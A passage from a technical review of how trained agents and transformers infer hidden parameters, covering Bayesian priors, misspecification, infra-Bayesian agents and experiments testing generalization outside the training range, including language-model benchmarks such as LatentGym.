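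The objection has some experimental support, because networks sometimes learn a more general rule than the one that minimises their training error. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems whose coefficients came from a fixed list, itself drawn from a Gaussian distribution. An exact Bayesian whose prior is the list predicts using a weighted average of the listed coefficients, so it does badly on problems with other coefficients. With up to about 64 entries on the list, the transformers behaved like this Bayesian. Beyond a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 entries, they behaved much more as if their prior were the Gaussian and solved new problems almost optimally, although they did not fully minimise their training error.

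The paper's title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead describe both behaviours as Bayesian, with a prior either on the tasks seen in training or on the distribution they were drawn from. They explain which one a network learns by a trade-off between fit to the training data and simplicity. With an intermediate number of training tasks, their networks first learned the general rule, then moved towards the prior on seen tasks as training continued. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) similarly defines an "extrapolative" mode as Bayesian prediction from the full distribution that generates the tasks.

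An experimenter who trains on a finite list of parameter values must therefore state which of the two priors the reference agent uses. But neither prior gives any probability to σ = 1.5, because the distribution behind the training noise levels stops at 1.2. The Gaussian, by contrast, gives some probability to every possible set of coefficients.

### When a fully visible task is partly hidden

A designer who expects an agent to face unfamiliar conditions can include them in the problem the agent has to solve. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that uncertainty about the test environment turns even a fully observed task into a partially observed one.

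In one example, an agent plays a game in which it sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture. A right guess earns 0 and ends the episode. The picture determines the label, so nothing seems to be hidden. With unlimited training pictures, the best policy would name the right label at once and need no memory. Standard reinforcement learning on a limited set also produces a policy without memory, which always gives the label it finds most likely. When this label is wrong for a new picture, the agent repeats it indefinitely.

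Suppose that, given the evidence from training, a new picture has a 70% probability of being a coat, 20% of being a shirt and 10% of being a dress, and an agent guesses until it is right. An agent that works by elimination guesses the labels in that order and makes 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't eliminate labels, so it has to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best method is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's posterior, which here gives 1.56 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses "coat" never finishes in the 30% of cases where the picture is a shirt or a dress.

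Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"). The designer starts with a prior over possible environments M and uses the training data D to form a posterior P(M|D). Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from this posterior. The full state of the POMDP is the pair (M,s), but the agent sees only s. In the clothing game, each M is a different way of labelling pictures that agrees with all the training examples. A wrong guess therefore gives the agent information about M, which it should use.

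The policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected return at test time, if the true environment is drawn from the designer's prior. This prior can be wider than the training distribution. In the sign-guessing game, a designer might think the noise at test time is equally likely to follow the training distribution or to be exactly 1.5. After readings of 0.8 and 0.3, that designer's best agent would be 88% sure. An agent using the training prior would be 96% sure, and one told that σ is 1.5 would be 73% sure.

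Computing P(M|D) is rarely possible in complex tasks. Ghosh and colleagues' approximation, LEEP, trains several policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. On four video games with randomly generated levels, LEEP outperformed ordinary PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth, but the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. LEEP samples only from the training levels, so it has no direct way to represent an amount of noise that none of them had.

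### Wrong priors and worst-case agents

Any prior wide enough to include σ = 1.5 still leaves out other possibilities. A prior is misspecified if it gives the true environment zero probability. If it gives the true environment any positive probability, it has a "grain of truth", and the agent's predictions for the policy it follows eventually become accurate. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that an agent in the real world can't assume its prior has a grain of truth, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis the agent could compute.

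A misspecified agent may still find a reasonable approximation. Gelb considers an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. If the results alternate between heads and tails, its forecast approaches 50%, the best it can do. But if the runs double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, even though the next run will be of the other side.

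A Bayesian agent may also become certain of something false when none of its hypotheses is true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses an agent that considers only two equally bad hypotheses about a fair coin. Suppose one is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other is that it lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, an unremarkable 55 heads in 100 tosses brings them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

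A prior with a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment some probability, still offers little protection in short episodes. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) analyses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment from its posterior and takes the best action for it. If payout rates lie between 0 and 1, using a wrong prior lowers the expected number of payouts in H pulls by at most 2H²ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the true one (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). If 1% of test episodes come from outside the training range, ε is 0.01 and the expected loss over ten pulls is at most 2 payouts. If 5% do, the bound is 10 payouts, the most that ten pulls can produce, so it guarantees nothing.

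*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) proposes infra-Bayesianism as a solution to misspecification. The framework separates uncertainty that the agent can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning them. The agent keeps a set of unweighted hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. After an observation, it also records the reward that each hypothesis predicted for the histories now ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

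Gelb supports the proposal with a betting game. An opponent selects one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of either answer, and the agent may bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent that assumes the selection is independent of its answers expects to gain five cents per bet. But an opponent who can predict both the agent's answers and the correct ones will select a question the agent gets wrong whenever there is one. This happens 75% of the time, so the agent loses about 48 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent includes such an opponent among its hypotheses and declines to bet.

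In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind. In their main experiment, one arm of a bandit gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a penalty of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. In the table, regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world.

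| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses of a badly wrong prior but did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right one. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret. The experiment also doesn't test misspecification in the strict sense, because both agents allowed for risky worlds from the start. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave them a probability of 1%, and the infra-Bayesian agent included them in its set. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented the method only for small problems with few outcomes and no changing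 state.

Worst-case reasoning still requires deciding what is possible. In the sign-guessing game, a simplified worst-case agent updates separately at each noise level and judges a guess by the least favourable one. If the highest noise level it considers is 1.2, it is 82% sure after readings of 0.8 and 0.3, which is too confident when σ is 1.5. Extending the set to 1.5 lowers its confidence to the correct 73%. But if the set has no upper limit, the worst case is noise so heavy that readings are worthless, and the agent would never give up any reward to wait for one.

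## Experiments with parameters outside the training range

Few studies have tested trained agents on parameters outside the training range, and most of these tests compare trained agents only with each other. They leave out the two baselines such a test needs, which are a Bayesian agent with the training prior and an agent told the true parameter. In simple tasks, one can partly make up for the missing baselines by calculating what a known rule would score.

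### A noisier sensor than any in training

Xiao trained three kinds of agent to guess a sign from noisy readings, with noise levels between 0.3 and 1.2, then tested them without further training at levels between 1.2 and 1.8. The first kind saw only the current reading, the second carried a running summary of the evidence, and the third carried a running mean and measure of uncertainty. The table gives averages over three training runs. Calibration error is the average gap between an agent's confidence when it guesses and how often it is right.

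| Agent | Return, noise 0.3–1.2 | Return, noise 1.2–1.8 | Calibration error, 0.3–1.2 | Calibration error, 1.2–1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 | not reported | not reported |
| Summary of evidence | 0.924 | 0.643 | 0.024 | 0.164 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 | 0.025 | 0.160 |

Xiao concludes that explicit uncertainty is especially useful when conditions change, but the returns only weakly support this. Outside the training range, the returns of the two agents with memory differ by 0.007, which is less than the variation between runs of either one. The best agent beats the one without memory by only 0.02.

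An agent that waits for a single reading above 0.8 or below −0.8, then guesses that reading's sign, would average about 0.91 in the training range and 0.64 outside it, matching the memoryless agent's scores. With the threshold at 1.75, the same rule would average about 0.70 outside the range, more than any of the trained agents, but only about 0.72 inside it. The trained agents therefore lost reward outside the range mainly because they stopped too early, and an agent can correct that without memory.

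The rise in calibration error is much larger than the differences in return, but it doesn't necessarily reflect bad inference. When an exact Bayesian agent with this training prior is 90% sure of the sign, it is right at most 80% of the time at a noise level of 1.5, and at most 73% at 1.8. The exact agent is overconfident by at least 9 percentage points on average over the test range, so more than half of the trained agents' 16-point error could come from the prior.

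How long an agent waited is better evidence that it inferred the noise. Xiao tested a series of fixed noise levels, and the agent with explicit uncertainty took steadily longer to decide as the noise increased. The memoryless rule would decide sooner, because heavy noise produces more extreme readings. An agent that added up its readings and stopped at a fixed total would also stop slightly sooner at a noise level of 1.8 than at 1.2. The longer waits suggest that the agent's estimate of the noise affected when it stopped, although it still stopped too soon.

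Xiao also trained an agent to match the simulator's posterior for the sign. Outside the training range, its return was 0.634 and its calibration error was 0.170, both slightly worse than without this training.

### More reliable reports about the tiger

Kuo and colleagues instead made observations more reliable in testing than in training. They trained agents on a version of the Tiger task with a moving tiger and reports that were 70% accurate, then tested them with reports that were 80% accurate. The agent trained to predict its observations had an average return of −15.94, compared with −25.56 for the agent trained only on reward. Kuo and colleagues call the first result near-optimal and attribute the difference to better representations of belief.

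The accuracy of the reports never varied in training, so the training prior gives all its probability to 70%. A Bayesian agent with this prior would keep treating reports as 70% accurate, however often they agreed. After five matching reports it would be 92% sure where the tiger was, when it should be 96% sure. It would therefore listen a little more than necessary, which reduces its reward only slightly. An agent can do well when the accuracy changes by following a fixed, cautious policy, without inferring the new accuracy.

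An agent could even match the better score while ignoring every report. Listening gives a reward of −1, and Kuo and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. An agent that always listened and never opened a door would have a return of −15.7 in a 30-step episode and −17.4 in a 40-step episode, the shortest and longest they list for this task.

Never opening a door may be the best policy in this experiment. Suppose the tiger can move between the last report and the opening of the door, and the episode continues afterwards. Even an unlimited run of matching reports would then leave the agent only 87% sure of the tiger's location when the door opens, and opening it is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 91% sure. Never opening a door would also be best with reports that are 70% accurate, so an agent could carry the policy over unchanged. The predictive agent's return varied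 between training runs, which suggests that some copies did open doors.

The plain agent scored −25.56, which is worse than never opening a door, so it must have opened the tiger's door too often. But it had already fallen short of the optimum when reports were 70% accurate, so the gap after the change may have existed before it.

Testing with less accurate reports than in training would be more demanding. If the tiger does not move between the last report and the opening of the door, three matching reports that are 80% accurate make the agent 95% sure, and opening a door then earns 4.8 on average. If the reports are only 70% accurate, opening after three matching reports loses 3.4 on average, so an agent that kept doing this would lose reward. To test for inference within an episode, an experimenter could instead vary the accuracy during training and hold back some values for testing. An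 agent that infers the accuracy should then wait for more matching reports in episodes where the reports often conflict.

Kuo and colleagues' other transfer test used the oracle bandit, where one arm's payout identifies the best arm. They trained agents on a version limited to arms 1 to 5, then on arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster. This test measures how quickly agents relearn through weight changes, not how they update beliefs within an episode.

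An agent that had learned the oracle's code as a general rule would need no relearning. The oracle's payout is a tenth of the target arm's number, so 0.8 means arm 8 even if 0.8 never occurred in training. But the first set of tasks doesn't establish that the same code applies beyond arm 5. The predictive agent's fast relearning shows that it kept something useful, which could be the habit of consulting the oracle first, part of the code, or just a memory that stores payouts accurately.

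### Controls that no longer work as expected

The effects of an agent's own actions can also change. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki studied this in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Science Advances, 2024; preprint 2022). Their agents steered towards a briefly visible target using noisy cues about their own movement. The researchers then changed how the controls affected the agents' movement.

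Such an agent has two sources of information about its position: a prediction from its own commands, and its observations. A Kalman filter, the Bayes filter for linear systems with Gaussian noise, combines them as

estimate = (1 − K) × prediction + K × observation

where K is larger when the observation is more reliable than the prediction. Suppose that K is 0.5 and the agent expects a command to carry it one metre. If the controls become twice as strong and the observation correctly indicates two metres, the filter estimates 1.5 metres. The filter is applying its rule correctly, but its model of the controls is out of date.

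Agents with separate modules for estimating the state, valuing it and choosing actions generalised better than less modular agents, which relied more on the outdated internal model and less on new observations. When estimating the state, the modular agents weighted predictions and observations by their relative uncertainty, much as a Bayes filter does. Since all the agents trained on the same task, the training prior alone can't explain why they generalised differently.

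### Whether more varied training helps

The most detailed evidence on unseen tasks comes from experiments that compare transformers with exact Bayesian solutions, though these transformers only make predictions and take no actions. This work goes back to a 2023 regression study by Raventós and colleagues. Their transformers solved unseen problems once they had trained on enough different problems, and did so by departing from the Bayesian solution whose prior covers only the training problems.

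Each problem had eight coefficients, and the transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples. A Bayesian whose prior is the list gives each listed set of coefficients w a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ²)

and averages the predictions. If the prior is instead the Gaussian from which the researchers drew the list, the best estimate comes from ridge regression. With a single coefficient this is

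ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.25 and the list contains only 0.5 and 2. After examples for which Σx² and Σxy are both 4, the Bayesian with the list favours 0.5 over 2 by about 400 to 1 and estimates 0.50, while ridge regression estimates 0.94. More examples would make the Bayesian with the list even more certain of the wrong value.

Raventós and colleagues gave the transformers more training examples for each entry in the list, to find the list length at which the transformers switched to ridge regression. The extra examples moved predictions towards the Bayesian answer for the list when it was shorter than that length, and towards ridge regression when it was longer.

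One possible explanation is that the transformers memorized a long list imprecisely. To test this, the researchers blurred every entry into a small Gaussian and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new problems. The transformers still did better than a Bayesian with this blurred prior, so imprecise memory alone does not explain the result.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold. Making a small network deeper or wider raised it, presumably because a larger network can store more of the list. Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given how quickly the space of possible problems grows.

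Later studies tested whether the general rule lasts if training continues. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measured how long networks follow the general rule before they begin to outperform it on their training tasks. The interval grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K measures the diversity of the training data. Raising K from 5,000 to 6,000 would quadruple the interval. The paper's hypothesis is that the network never specialises when K is above about 7,000.

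*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) predicts a less lasting form of generality for models trained on documents generated from a mixture of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, but a solution specialised in the training topics eventually replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The specialised solution's excess loss is about half the number of parameters in the document-generating process, divided by the number of training tokens. At ten tokens per parameter the excess is 0.05, and it shrinks as the data grow.

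Wurgaft and colleagues also found that their networks lost the general rule, and that the time this took grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. A network tested early in training may therefore look general only because it has not yet had time to specialise. The researchers modelled a network's predictions as a weighted average of the two Bayesian answers, with weights that change during training. With three fitted parameters, this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. The studies disagree about whether enough variety makes the general rule permanent.

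In all of these experiments on lists, the unseen tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) comes closer to testing an out-of-range parameter. It restricts the training coefficients to a cap of a sphere, centered on a fixed direction, and tests the transformer on coefficients from the rest of the sphere.

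When the true coefficients lie outside the cap, the best a Bayesian with this training prior can do is choose the closest permitted coefficients. If the sphere has radius 1 and the closest permitted direction is 60° away, the average squared error for standard Gaussian inputs without noise is 2 − 2cos 60° = 1, the same as the error from always predicting zero.

Transformers trained on a wide enough cap (about 45° to 120°, depending on the test) did better than this Bayesian outside it. Those trained on narrower caps did badly outside them, but inside them the narrow prior let them learn from fewer examples than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the coefficients.

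In the sign-guessing game, the equivalent general rule would be to estimate the noise from the spread of the readings, with no upper limit, and weight the evidence accordingly. Xiao's agents didn't learn this rule well enough to stay calibrated, although their training noise varied continuously instead of coming from a list. Varied training values may not be enough if their range is narrow. Ten readings also give only a rough estimate of the noise, so relying on the training range improves results inside it.

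Agents that act may need more than one kind of variety in their training tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both the layout and the reward function of a small grid world. For a version of RL² trained on recorded random behaviour, adding either new layouts or new reward functions improved performance on unseen tasks, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a diverse mixture of both.

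### Teaching language models with Bayesian guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on a Bayesian agent's choices in a flight recommendation task to see whether the skill carries over. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Each of the 624 possible users has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

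An exact Bayesian assistant is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Without fine-tuning, three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) stayed at 36% to 38%, barely above chance. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on the correct answers and another on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in early rounds. They then tested the models on two new tasks, recommending hotels and choosing real products from a simulated web shop. The table gives the range of final-round accuracy across the three models.

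| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels, not in training | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Web shopping, not in training | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

On every task, all three models learned better from the Bayesian guesses than from the correct answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that can't yet be inferred from the user's choices, so it is partly noise as a training signal. The Bayesian guess depends only on those choices, which gives the model a consistent rule to learn.

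The fine-tuned models were trained only on flights described by four features, but they also handled flights with two to eight. Their accuracy relative to the Bayesian assistant fell only moderately as the number of features increased. Gemma trained on Bayesian recommendations was the most sensitive of the three Gemma versions to how informative a user's choice was. It learned more from a choice between flights that differed in one feature than from less informative choices.

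This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than facts about flights. However, in every task a user with fixed preferences chooses among options, and the model infers those preferences. The hotel and shopping tests change only the subject and the features, so they don't show what would happen if the evidence became less reliable. The models also learned by imitation, and Qiu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

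The test with 500 human users does include less reliable evidence. The simulated users always chose the flight that best matched their preferences, but people sometimes chose flights that conflicted with the preferences they had stated. All the models and the Bayesian assistant did worse with people. The models trained on the assistant's recommendations now did better than the assistant itself.

This can happen because of the assistant's assumptions. The assistant updates on whether each possible set of preferences is compatible with the user's choice. If it treats an incompatible choice as impossible, a single careless choice rules out the user's true preferences, and no later evidence can restore them. A language model that imitates the assistant imperfectly may not rule them out completely. It may also have learned in earlier training that people tend to prefer cheap flights.

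Tsvilodub and colleagues added noise in a more controlled way, by making some of the simulated user's choices random. One random choice did not significantly change how often the fine-tuned models agreed with the Bayesian assistant, but three significantly lowered it. This test can't show whether the models handled the noise well, because the assistant is the wrong standard if its model of the user is wrong. A fine-tuned model that sensibly discounted strange choices would disagree with the assistant more often.

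### Hidden patterns across a series of tasks

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, June 2026) presents a suite of tests in which the hidden parameter links a series of tasks. In one game, a language-model agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. It plays ten times in a row. In one version, every target comes from the same three numbers, but the agent isn't told this.

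A correct guess on turn t earns 1 − 0.02t. Binary search takes nine guesses on average and so earns 0.82. An agent that knows the three numbers can start with the middle one and needs only 1.67 guesses on average, which earns 0.97.

A Bayesian agent could discover the pattern quickly. A second target that matches the first is 333 times more likely if targets come from a set of three than if they are drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000. An agent that had given the set of three a prior probability of only 1%, and even draws the other 99%, would now be 77% sure of the set of three. Trying an old target first adds at most about one guess if wrong and saves about eight if right, so it is worth doing once the chance of being right exceeds roughly one in nine.

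Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often restarted binary search in every game. In one series, Claude still did so in the ninth game. In another version of the task, Gemini wrote that all nine earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, then first guessed 5,365. Telling the models the pattern sometimes made them do worse, because they applied it too rigidly. These failures show that the tests can detect a lack of adaptation, but not how common it is among the best models, since stronger models now exist.

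Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, either on single games or on series of ten games, with the total reward over the series as the training signal. The table gives the results for number guessing, averaged over three kinds of pattern that occurred in training. The first-game figures are calculated from the reported final reward and percentage gain.

| Version of the model | First game | Last game | Total for ten games |
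|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2.23 |
| Trained on single games | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.36 |
| Trained on series | 0.36 | 0.63 | 5.78 |

The two trained versions began equally well, but only the one trained on series improved from game to game, which is good evidence that it learned to use earlier games. It still played poorly, since binary search with no memory of earlier games would total 7.5 to 8.2, depending on the range of numbers. In a separate comparison, training on four different games together raised the total to 7.92.

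To separate exploration from exploitation, the researchers let one agent play the first few games and then handed its history to another to finish the series. They measured exploration by changing only the first agent and exploitation by changing only the second. In number guessing, the version trained on series improved later rewards by 0.7% to 17.4% as the explorer and by 13% to 30% as the exploiter. The exploitation score also includes general skill at the game, but the nearly equal rewards in the first game suggest that skill accounts for little of the difference.

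Results on unseen patterns were mixed. In number guessing, the version trained on series totalled 6.11 on a pattern held back from training, while the version trained on single games totalled 4.03. In the secretary problem, an agent sees 20 scores one at a time and must accept one without going back. Accepting the highest earns 1, and any other choice earns at most 0.5. The version trained on series failed to adapt in this task.

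In each training series for this game, the highest score always came first, always came second, or was the only one above 0.6. In the held-back pattern, the scores rose steadily, so the highest was always last. An agent that always waited for the last score would total 10. The model trained on series totalled 4.31, the model trained on single games 4.43, and the untrained model 4.33. An agent that has learned to accept early never sees the later scores, so it misses the evidence that the pattern has changed.

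Models that were shown the correct answer after every game in training came to depend on that information, and lost about 0.5 points of total reward when tests revealed only success or failure. Models trained with only success-or-failure feedback maintained their performance under both kinds of feedback.

The hardest test used a game absent from training. Models trained on series from three games beat the untrained model on the fourth by 14% on average, with gains ranging from 2% in the secretary problem to 21% in Hangman. In number guessing, their reward fell slightly over the series, from about 0.35 to 0.32. Mittal and colleagues did not include a model trained on single games in this comparison, so the gain may come from better play in general rather than from learning to look for patterns.
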